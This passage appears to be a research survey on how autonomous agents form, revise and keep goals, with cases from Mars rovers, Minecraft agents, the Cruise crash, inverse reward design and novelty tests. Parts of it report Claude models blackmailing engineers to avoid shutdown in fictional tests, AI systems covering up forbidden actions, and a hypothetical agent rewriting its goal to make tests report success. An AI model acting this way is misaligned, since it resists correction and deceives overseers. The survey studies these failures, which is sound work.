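McKenney and Ruml ran this planner in 200 random worlds of seven by seven squares. On average, its ship did better than ships that patrolled a fixed route or moved to protect a cargo ship after an attack. Only a planner that could see the submarines did better. The ship also began to patrol without being told to. But they did not run ARTUE in these worlds, only simple strategies like those its developers had compared it with. The experiment shows that an agent can respond sensibly to surprises without forming explicit goals, but not that it does so as well as ARTUE.

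Both approaches depend on designers to anticipate what matters. ARTUE will rescue sailors from a sinking ship only if it has a principle about rescue, and a cost-minimising planner will do so only if someone has assigned a cost to their deaths. However, the planner can protect a cargo ship in ways its designers never considered, and it weighs one danger against another without a rule for each combination.

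### Telling a problem from a harmless anomaly

An agent that forms a goal after every surprise can waste the time it needs for its mission. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues give the example of a student who hears unexpected loud music. The music is a problem if she is studying for an exam, but not if she is doing her laundry.

In one definition, a discrepancy is a problem if the agent has a pending goal that no plan can achieve without first removing the discrepancy. The agent must also have an explanation that traces the discrepancy to a cause other than one of its own goals. It then forms the goal of removing that cause.

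The main test uses a simulated underwater vehicle that prepares a harbour for shipping. Its goals are to clear mines from two areas of a shipping lane and return home. On the way to the first area, it finds an unexpected mine outside the lane. No ship will pass there, so the vehicle leaves the mine alone. Between the two areas, it finds another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane. It forms a new goal, "no mine at this location", makes a plan to clear the mine and then returns to its original task.

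The definition may not strictly cover the second mine. The vehicle could presumably pass it and still achieve all three of its listed goals, as it did with the first. The program detects the problem because its designers wrote an explanation pattern for mines that applies only inside the lane. The safe passage of ships is missing from the vehicle's list of goals, and this pattern substitutes for it.

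Kondrakunta and colleagues compared this vehicle with one that tried to clear every mine it found and one that ignored all unexpected mines. Six ships set out through the lane after a fixed delay of 0 to 2 simulated seconds from when the vehicle started work, and the score was the number of ships that got through. The results are averages over ten runs for each mine scenario.

- When the ships left immediately, few got through with any of the vehicles.
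- When they left after 0.5 or 1 second, the selective vehicle saved two more ships than the one that cleared everything, if there were a medium or high number of mines. With few mines, the two did almost equally well.
- From 1.5 seconds on, all three vehicles had finished the clearing they intended to do, so more time made no difference.

Recognising problems was useful when there were many distractions and little time. The vehicle that cleared everything eventually cleared the lane, but it spent its first half-second on mines outside the lane as well as those in the first area.

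The method does not determine which cause the agent should remove. In another version of the work, Kondrakunta and colleagues use an explanation pattern in which an enemy submarine entered the area and laid the mine, so the vehicle forms the goal of apprehending the submarine. Removing the mine protects the next ship through the lane. Catching the submarine could prevent more mines but could also take the vehicle away from its work. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that no definition of a correct set of goals is accepted outside particular test problems. The program forms both of the vehicle's new goals by inserting an object or agent from the explanation into a goal template of the form "remove this".

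### Meta-goals and the low battery

An agent may also need a new goal because of its own state. In Sifakis's architecture, an *operating condition* is something that must be true of the agent for it to carry out its mission, such as having enough battery charge. When an operating condition fails, the proactive module produces a *meta-goal*, a set of goals that could each restore the condition. It then chooses one and passes it to the reactive module, which plans how to achieve it.

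In Sifakis's example, a driverless car's battery falls below 15%. The meta-goal contains three candidate goals: recharge at station A, recharge at station B or return to base. The car checks which are feasible, applies the relevant rules, and compares the advantages and disadvantages of the remaining options. Suppose the car has enough charge for 40 kilometres. Station A is 50 kilometres away, so the car cannot reach it. Station B is 10 kilometres away but reserved for ambulances. The base is 20 kilometres away and has a free charger, so the car goes there.

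Sifakis's design allows a system to break rules of this kind. If the car had only enough charge for 15 kilometres, it could choose station B even though the rule still applied, provided that the values its designers gave it ranked staying operational above obeying the reservation.

Operating conditions can also include what an agent knows and how others treat it. A car with an outdated map could form the goal of updating it. If a faulty sensor makes a factory robot deliver packages to the wrong places, other agents may stop trusting the robot. It could then ask for a sensor check, make some test deliveries or ask people to verify its work.

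Designers can store candidate goals in advance (stored goals), write rules that generate them (which can produce template goals), or have the agent learn them. Without any candidates, the agent forms no intention to fix the problem, so it may detect a fault that nobody foresaw and do nothing about it. Sifakis leaves open how an agent would learn a suitable candidate for such a fault.

### OaK and goals built from learned features

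To form a new-concept goal, an agent has to learn a concept and then find a reason to bring about the condition it describes. Robots that invent predicates do part of this. The simulated robot that learned the predicate "the drawer is open" could use it as an intermediate step in later plans, but people chose its final goals, such as picking up the hammer.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, has proposed an architecture in which an agent would keep producing such intermediate goals by itself. Sutton presented it in 2025 under the name OaK, for "Options and Knowledge". The designers provide a reward signal, and the agent repeats the following steps:

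1. It builds a new feature, a measurable property of its situation, out of features it already has.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of reaching a state in which the feature is strongly present.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the subproblem, together with a rule for when to stop. Researchers call this an *option*.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way.
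5. It plans with these models, so that it can consider "go to the lift" as one step instead of hundreds of small movements.

The agent also records which features and options prove useful and replaces the others. Over time, it can build new features from earlier ones, so its subproblems can become more abstract.

The subproblem must not tempt the agent to reach the feature at any price. Sutton, Machado and colleagues had worked on this earlier, in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In a simplified form, the agent maximises

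R₁ + … + R_T + v(S_T) + b · f(S_T)

where R₁ to R_T are the ordinary rewards until the option stops, v(S_T) is the reward the agent expects to collect after stopping in state S_T, f(S_T) is the strength of the feature there, and b is the size of the bonus for reaching it.

Suppose a delivery robot has formed a feature for being beside a lift, and the bonus for getting there is 6. The short route leads through broken glass and carries a penalty of 10. The longer route carries a penalty of 4. If the robot's expected future reward is the same beside the lift as where it is now, the short route has a value of 6 − 10 = −4, the long route 6 − 4 = 2, and staying put 0, so the robot learns to take the long route. If it counted only the steps to the lift, it would learn to drive over the glass, and that option would be of little use to a planner.

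Sutton, Machado and colleagues implemented the later steps, from setting a subproblem to planning with the resulting model, in small grid worlds using features they had chosen themselves. The resulting options were much more likely to be useful in planning than options that ignored the reward, such as taking the shortest path to a doorway. The experiments did not test whether an agent can keep inventing good features. Sutton has said that this problem is unsolved, as is the related one of making neural networks learn continually without losing earlier knowledge or the ability to learn more. OaK is a proposal for reaching new-concept goals, and only some of its parts have working examples.

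Even a complete OaK agent would form its subproblems to help it earn a reward that people had defined. Although it could learn to value being beside a lift, it could not decide that the deliveries were no longer worth making.

### Agents that set themselves goals for practice

Some agents set goals mainly to learn from pursuing them. They have to avoid goals that are too easy or impossible, since neither kind teaches them much. A common solution is to choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. Suppose a robot's success rate has risen from 94% to 95% at pushing a block and from 20% to 45% at stacking blocks, but has stayed at 0% at lifting a block that is glued to the table. Its progress on the three goals is 1, 25 and 0 percentage points. If it chooses goals in proportion to progress, it will practise stacking about 96% of the time and never try to lift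 the glued block.

In *CURIOUS* (2019), Colas, Fournier and colleagues used learning progress to decide what a simulated robot arm should practise. The measure counted falls in success as well as rises, so the robot returned to skills it was forgetting. These were template goals, because the researchers defined the types of goal beforehand and the robot chose a type and filled in the target positions.

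Language models can propose goals in words, which makes combined goals much easier to form. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early example, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft. The language model proposes a task based on what the agent has and has already done, writes a program to carry it out, and stores the program if it works. When the proposed tasks were replaced with random ones, the agent discovered 93% fewer kinds of item, because many random tasks were too hard when they came up. The rest of the agent stayed the same, so this comparison is unusually direct evidence that the choice of goals matters.

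Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent that plays three-dimensional video games. It first learns from recordings of people playing. Then, in a game it has not seen before, a Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The developers train the next version of the agent on these scored attempts. DeepMind reported that the agent improved at tasks it had previously failed, without further human demonstrations. If the scoring model accepts a failed attempt, however, the next version may learn to repeat the failure.

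*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to groups of agents that learn from one another. Three language-model agents play in separate Minecraft worlds. Each in-game morning, an agent sets itself a goal and plans the steps, then spends the day writing and running short programs to carry them out. At dawn the game pauses, and the agent records what happened and what might be useful again. Each agent's memories of places and events stay private, but general lessons and working programs go into a shared store. Every two days, another component merges duplicate lessons and tries to reconcile contradictory ones, for instance by working out that one holds by day and the other at night.

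Yuan and colleagues ran ten groups of three agents for 30 game days with each of four language models. Some agents obtained obsidian, which requires a diamond pickaxe to mine, with all four models, and some entered the Nether, a dangerous separate region of the game, with three of them. The researchers compared methods using one model, and with it neither of two earlier systems, Voyager and Echo, reached either milestone in the same time. The agents also died less often than agents that used the same language model and planner but had no lasting memory or stored skills. A new group with a different language model survived and explored substantially better when it received the accumulated knowledge.

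These gains probably come more from the agents' memory than from their freedom to choose goals. The comparison agents without lasting memory had the same planner, so they could presumably set daily goals too. All the main runs used the same starting world, so the results do not show how well the agents would do on different terrain. People have written a great deal about Minecraft online, so the language models very likely knew about obsidian and the Nether before the first game day. The agents could therefore form goals nobody had assigned them by relying largely on concepts that people had already described.

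### Choosing targets on Mars

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software that NASA has used on several Mars rovers, has far less freedom. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and scientists usually exchange instructions and data with a rover only a few times a day. Without AEGIS, the Curiosity rover would often have to wait after a drive for people to look at its pictures and choose a rock to study. AEGIS finds rocks in the pictures, measures properties such as size, shape and brightness, and ranks the rocks by criteria that the scientists have set. The rover then fires a laser at the top-ranked rock and analyses the light from the vaporised material to find out what the rock contains.

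*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2017) reports on the use of AEGIS over 2.5 kilometres of terrain new to the rover. AEGIS picked the kind of material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. It forms the simplest template goals, such as "measure this rock", and never changes the criteria for choosing targets.

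This restriction also makes the 93% meaningful, because the scientists had decided in advance which material they wanted. A rover that set its own criteria might stop at a kind of rock that no one had thought to ask for. The stop could lead to an important discovery or waste a morning, and the scientists could not tell which from how well the rock matched the rover's criteria.

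## What the designer's objective means in an unforeseen situation

Designers write an objective, or a rule that serves it, with certain situations in mind. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco followed such a rule in a situation the rule did not fit. A human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

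### Pulling over with a person under the car

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact was. It would have made an emergency stop if it had registered a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane.

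The taxi hit the woman with its front bumper, but just before impact its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The taxi came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and set off again a twentieth of a second later. The software never detected that someone was underneath, but it stopped the car, which had reached 7.7 mph, after detecting that one wheel was turning out of step with the others.

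Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the taxi might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The manoeuvre was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but may not be the safest course of action. Koopman argues that the car had enough information to flag that it might have hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, and that it should not have moved again without a remote operator's permission.

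The immediate causes were the software's errors about the impact and the lane. Better perception would have prevented the dragging without any change to the car's objectives. But the rule to pull over also left out its purpose. Pulling over normally protects people because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but that doesn't justify moving the car when doing so would injure someone. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. Even with no better information than the software had about where the impact was, such a driver could know that moving might be worse than staying put.

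### The written reward as evidence

A reward function assigns points to what an agent does, and the agent normally treats it as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer was considering.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later comes to a field of lava, which Alice never thought about, so any value her reward function gives to lava is an accident.

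The robot's reward for a route is w · φ, where φ counts the features of the route, such as squares of grass, and w holds the points for each feature. If w̃ is the set of points that Alice wrote down and M̃ is the environment she designed them for, the probability that she really wanted w is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the robot's belief beforehand, φ̃ is what the robot would encounter on average in M̃ if it followed w̃, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written. The fraction is large if her choice leads to better behaviour in M̃, judged by w, than the alternatives would have.

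Suppose Alice could have written only two reward functions. One sends the robot over 8 squares of dirt, and the other sends it over 2 of dirt and 4 of grass. She chose the first. If she wants to subtract 1 point for each square of dirt and 3 for each square of grass, the routes are worth −8 and −14 to her, and with β = 1 she would make this choice with probability e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁴), or 99.8%. If grass is no worse to her than dirt, the routes are worth −8 and −6, and the probability is only 12%. If the robot initially assigned these two possibilities equal probability, it should now assign 89% to the one in which Alice dislikes grass.

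Her choice provides no such information about lava, because M̃ contains no lava and the points for it are multiplied by zero for every reward function she could have written. Reading her reward function should therefore not change what the robot believes about the value of lava.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth +10, 0 or −10. It can cross 2 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, or go around the lava on 8 squares of dirt.

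| Route | Lava worth +10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 18 | −2 | −22 | −2 | −22 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If Alice's reward function happens to give lava 0 points, a robot that takes it literally crosses the lava, because that route scores −2 and the route around it scores −8. A robot that is uncertain about the reward and maximises its average score over the possible rewards also crosses the lava, so uncertainty alone is not enough to keep it safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which takes it around the lava.

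If the strange squares are harmless, the cautious robot gives up 6 points by going around them, and if they are worth +10 each, it gives up 26. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, such a robot avoids a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better.

Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot compares each route with. If it scores routes relative to crossing the lava, then crossing always scores 0, while the detour scores −26, −6 or +14. The detour's worst score is now below 0, so the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several points of comparison and got the best results with the average features of the training environment, which contains no lava. They warn that the right choice probably depends on the situation.

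They tested the method on simulated maps in which 5% of the squares were lava, and counted how often the robot entered a lava square. It reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also did well when it had no indicator for lava and saw each square as a list of 50 raw measurements. It did much worse when Alice's reward function relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The labels were not a simple weighting of the measurements, so the robot had more trouble working out which reward functions fitted her choice and how unsure of them it should be. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label some lava as a target.

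This kind of caution probably would not have helped the Cruise taxi. Its software had misclassified the collision as an ordinary side impact, so a planner that became cautious in unfamiliar situations would have had little to react to. Inverse reward design also requires a record of the environment the designer had in mind, and a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one. If the robot could describe terrain only by its colour, perhaps no simple weighting of colours would express what Alice wanted.

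### Goals that come apart after training

Alice's reward function was incomplete, but a trained agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, it might go to the wrong place in a new maze while still navigating well, whereas bumping into walls would show that it had lost a skill.

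The classic demonstration, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in the early 2020s, used the video game CoinRun. An agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the coin was somewhere else, the agent got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. A similar agent, trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents collected all the keys, although half were useless.

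The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" earn the same reward in every training level, just as "green" and "grue" both fit every emerald observed so far. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that even perfect training data do not remove it. If engineers train a model to label computer code and every training label is correct, the model may learn either to give the correct label or to give the label an engineer would give. The two policies give different labels only for code that misleads engineers, which is where a correct label would be most useful.

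An agent using inverse reward design would consider both goals, but an agent trained in the ordinary way acts on one of them, and its designers find out which when the two goals require different actions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it would act on. They trained 108 small agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it went to.

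Nothing in the training had determined these choices, but they were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

so that a lead of 2 points means a preference of 88%. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the others. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also continued to value features of their first object after the second round of training, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agent came to value it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second object. Reversing the order of training could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing.

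These are tiny networks in simple mazes. But if larger systems behave similarly, developers cannot assume that a new objective replaces an agent's old one. This would matter for language models, which companies train in several stages, some of them meant to shape the model's values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines a failure of this kind at Anthropic. In fictional tests, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had been chat, but in the tests they used software tools on their own. The paper concludes that the safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned earlier from human writing, including science fiction about AI. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent learned the wrong goal from the reward itself.

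Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the model did not misbehave. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included the model's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then tried a different kind of dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. When they skipped the last step in preparing this dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, the rate was 19%.

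A model can score well on a test even if its behavior has improved only in similar situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The advice dataset provides more convincing evidence because it is so unlike the test, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit.

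In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples but different documents could end up with different values. This is goal-environment ambiguity in a language model, and designers can partly remedy it by explaining what the examples leave open.

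The problem persists despite this remedy. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team now works on detecting such misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* show that teaching reasons works better than teaching actions alone, but they used older models and a limited set of tests, so they do not show that a model will keep its intended objective in every situation.

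### Carrying an objective into a new ontology

When an agent revises its ontology, its objective may no longer refer to anything. In the cases discussed so far, the agent could represent what its designer wanted, even if it pursued something else. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it has to work out what it is supposed to maintain.

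Designers could avoid the problem by defining the objective in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and a reading is only a stand-in for it. For example, an agent whose objective is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could hold a lamp to the thermometer without heating the room.

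De Blanc's alternative is to translate. The agent looks for a function φ that matches each state s of the new ontology to states t of the old one, with probabilities if the match is not exact. It then values the new state at

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

where U_old is the utility function its designers wrote. To find φ, the agent also needs a function that translates in the opposite direction. It can then predict the effect of an action in the new ontology by translating a state into the old one, applying the action there and translating the result back. The agent chooses the pair of functions that makes such predictions, in both directions, agree as closely as possible with those of the original models, and it does the same for predictions of what its sensors will show.

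In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end kept its utility of 1 and the other squares had 0, as most people would expect.

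An even smaller ontology shows what can go wrong. Suppose a program manages a refrigerator full of vaccines, and its model has only two states, cold and warm. Cold has a utility of 1 and warm has a utility of 0. A light shows blue when the refrigerator is cold and red when it is warm. The program then learns a better model with four states. To match the light's readings exactly, it has to translate the four states as follows.

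| New state | How often the light is blue | Match in the old ontology | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | Cold | 1 |
| Cool | 100% | Cold | 1 |
| Near the limit | 70% | 0.7 cold, 0.3 warm | 0.7 |
| Warm | 0% | Warm | 0 |

Freezing ruins many vaccines, so the designers would have given "frozen" a utility of 0 if they had thought of it. The translation gives it 1 because the old ontology doesn't distinguish frozen from cool. The 0.7 is no better justified, because it reflects how often a light is blue, which need not be related to how many doses survive near the limit. A translation can preserve everything the old model predicted and still lose the purpose of the objective, because the old model didn't include that purpose.

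De Blanc presents the method as a way to open the discussion and lists several limits. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search in the corridor example also found several translations that no small change would improve, so an agent might settle on a bad one.

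Many agents that learn concepts avoid a crisis in de Blanc's sense. A robot that invents the predicate "the drawer is open" keeps its older predicates, so a goal stated in them still has meaning. But the vaccine program would have the same trouble if it kept "cold" and added "frozen", because frozen vaccines would still count as safe under its goal. Inverse reward design suggests a better response, which is that the program should avoid freezing the vaccines or ask. The designers considered no situation that distinguished frozen from cool, so their utility function is no evidence that they value the two equally.

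### Who may authorise a new objective

Asking assumes that somebody else has the authority to answer. Researchers disagree about how much of that authority a system should have itself.

The roboticist Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues propose that people should set a robot's purposes, meaning what designers or users want from it, and that the robot should derive its goals from them. Their framework is for robots that keep learning on their own, which may otherwise learn skills that nobody needs. The robot represents a purpose internally as a "desire" that does not depend on any particular environment, and then forms specific goals for the environment it is in. For example, a robot whose purpose is to keep a kitchen tidy could form the goal of putting an unfamiliar gadget in a drawer, although nobody had told it about gadgets or drawers.

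A fixed purpose leaves the robot largely free to choose its means, so it can work for weeks without contact. It also gives people a standard by which to judge each new goal. But the robot can apply that standard only as it has represented it, and it can make errors both when it turns the purpose into a desire and when it derives a goal from the desire. Cruise's engineers had derived "stop in the outermost lane" from the purpose of keeping people safe, but in a case where it mattered, that goal did not serve the purpose. A fixed purpose may also omit something its designers would have cared about. For example, a robot whose purpose is to tidy the kitchen could fully serve that purpose while throwing away a child's drawing.

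Under a second arrangement, the system proposes new goals and a person decides. Dusparic (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, describes a system that detects that it cannot reach its goal. It must then assess whether partly reaching the goal would be better than failing, and look for suitable substitutes. It could report to a person that the goal is out of reach and list the states it can reach instead. Designers could also mark in advance which goals the system may change by itself. Dusparic argues that work on building ethical principles into such systems should come before giving them full control over their own behaviour.

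A person who reviews a proposal may notice the frozen vaccines or the child's drawing. The main objection to relying on human review is that people are slow and often absent. Cruise's remote operators in Arizona were connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the woman. Koopman's recommendation partly meets this objection, because a car that stays where it is until someone gives permission does not need a fast answer. It would not help a car stopped on a railway crossing, where waiting is dangerous. A reviewer also sees only the options the system has generated, described in the system's own terms. If the vaccine program requested permission to keep the refrigerator "cold", a pharmacist would agree without realizing that the program counted freezing temperatures as "cold".

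The most permissive position allows the system to revise its own goals. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose two control loops for agents built on language models. Such agents can drift from their task as their record of intermediate results grows. A fast loop keeps the agent to its current goal, for example by repeating its original instructions. A slow loop takes over if the agent keeps failing despite these corrections, which may mean that the task has changed or that the goal was badly stated. The slow loop can reword the goal, divide it into new subgoals or refer the matter to a person. Wang and colleagues argue that mixing correction with goal revision makes an agent either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled drift.

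An agent that can revise its goals can keep working when its instructions become impossible to follow and nobody is available to change them. But repeated failure is weak evidence that a goal is wrong, because the right goal may be hard to achieve. An agent that cannot make a program pass its tests might revise its goal from "fix the program" to "make the tests report success", which would end its failures. The agent would also judge the revision by the values it learned in training. If those values had misgeneralised, revising its goals would make the error worse, and the agent would record the change as an improvement.

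Neither Dusparic nor Wang and colleagues report experiments, so the choice between these arrangements rests mostly on argument and on cases like the Cruise accident. A single system could combine them. The vaccine program might be allowed to decide when to run the compressor, required to ask before accepting a temperature nobody had approved, and barred from deciding whether to keep the vaccines. To follow these rules, it would have to detect when it was changing its objective. A program that translates "frozen" as "cold" would not detect the change, so it would not ask for approval.

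## Tests with undisclosed changes

Developers who know how an environment will change can prepare their system for that change. HYDRA, for instance, recovered when a cart became ten times as heavy, but its designers had included the cart's mass among the numbers it could alter. Such a result shows that a repair method works, but it is little evidence of how the system would cope with a change its designers had never considered. A fair test therefore has to hide the change from the agent and the people who build it.

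In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) call such experiments double-blind. One team builds the agent, and a separate team invents the changes and runs the tests. Kejriwal and Thomas developed GNOME for these experiments, a Monopoly simulator with a program that generates changes to the game. Agent developers can practise on a public version of the generator, but the version used for evaluations, with about 45 to 50 changes, stays secret.

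In Monopoly, a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them, and Boardwalk normally shares its colour with Park Place. If testers turn only Boardwalk lime green, its owner can build on it without owning Park Place. If they turn both properties lime green, the best strategy stays the same. An agent whose developers had prepared it to react to new colours might treat the two cases alike, whereas an agent that understood the building rule would not.

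An agent can still exploit accidental clues when the changes are kept secret, such as a difference in how the simulator formats its data. Kejriwal and Thomas ask developers not to exploit such clues and acknowledge that the tests depend partly on good faith.

### The SAIL-ON protocol

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used this separation. Holder and colleagues report that it selected ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them. Each agent had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight kinds of novelty in three domains, plus another domain relevant to the military.

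In a trial, the agent faces a series of problems, such as games of Monopoly, and is not told how many will be normal. In a tournament of 40 games, the first nine might follow the usual rules and the rest changed ones. The agent cannot stop to retrain, and it has to signal when it detects a possible change. The evaluators also test a baseline agent, which plays the normal game as well as current methods allow but cannot adapt. They repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points.

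The evaluators score detection by counting the trials with a correct alarm, as in the OTACON study. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, shows why simpler measures are misleading. In its Angry Birds trials, one agent correctly labelled 93% of levels as normal or changed, but in 16% of trials it raised an alarm before anything had changed.

Two ratios measure how well an agent copes. *Novelty reaction performance* (NRP) compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it, and *performance task improvement* (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

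NRP = A_after / B_before

PTI = A_after / (A_after + B_after)

where A is the performance of the adaptive agent and B that of the baseline. Suppose a trial has 50 normal games followed by 100 changed ones, with these results.

| Games | Baseline wins | Adaptive agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 before the change | 30 | 30 |
| 100 after the change | 20 | 45 |
| First 10 after the change | 2 | 1 |
| Last 10 after the change | 2 | 6 |

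The baseline won 60% of its games before the change, so NRP is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, meaning the agent recovered three quarters of normal performance. PTI is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20) = 0.69, where 0.5 would mean that adapting gave no advantage. The programme also calculated PTI for the first and last tenth of the changed games, which here gives 0.33 and 0.75. This agent did worse than the baseline in the first tenth, while it was still learning, but won three times as often as the baseline in the last tenth.

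NRP alone can mislead because some changes make a task harder or easier for every agent. After one change to Angry Birds in Pinto and colleagues' experiment, an agent scored only about a seventh of what the baseline agents had scored before the change. The game had become much harder, but the agent had adapted well, scoring nearly three times as much as the baseline agents over the last ten levels. Another change made the game easier. The experiment's other agent then exceeded the baseline agents' score from before the change, but by the end it was doing slightly worse than the baseline agents, which had not adapted at all.

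PTI does not show how well either agent performs. An agent that wins 3% of its games while the baseline wins 1% scores 0.75, the same as an agent that wins 60% while the baseline wins 20%.

### What the programme learned

SAIL-ON's agents did not need to detect changes accurately to recover from them. Holder and colleagues explain that some agents were resilient because their methods did not depend on the details that changed. For example, a Monopoly player that looks up the rent before every decision does not have to notice that rents have risen. Detection also uses time and computing power that the agent could spend on playing. An agent's detection score is therefore weak evidence of whether it will cope with a change.

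In the last phase, agents also had to describe each change in a language agreed with the evaluators. As with Coltrane, these descriptions did little to help them adapt.

Agents that act in their environment had an advantage over those that only classify what they see. An agent playing Monopoly gets feedback from every move and can experiment to learn more, while an image classifier that is shown a new kind of animal needs someone to provide labels.

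The programme found no reliable way to tell in advance how hard a change would be. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measure instead how much a change disrupts a population of players that never adapt. Every strategy plays every other, before and after the change, and the impact of a change N is

Impact(N) = average of |W_after(i, j) − W_before(i, j)| over all pairs i ≠ j

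where W(i, j) is the share of games that strategy i wins against strategy j. A pair whose result moves from 70% to 40% contributes 0.3. They applied the measure to 30 strategies and 20 changes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about cooperation and betrayal. In poker they used 10 strategies and 5 changes, such as letting a straight beat a flush, and scored players by their share of the money. Some poker strategies suffered from rule changes that looked harmless. But the measure misses a change that makes every strategy play worse if each pair still splits its wins, or its money, as before.

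Keeping the changes secret also makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results, although Holder and colleagues consider the secrecy essential.

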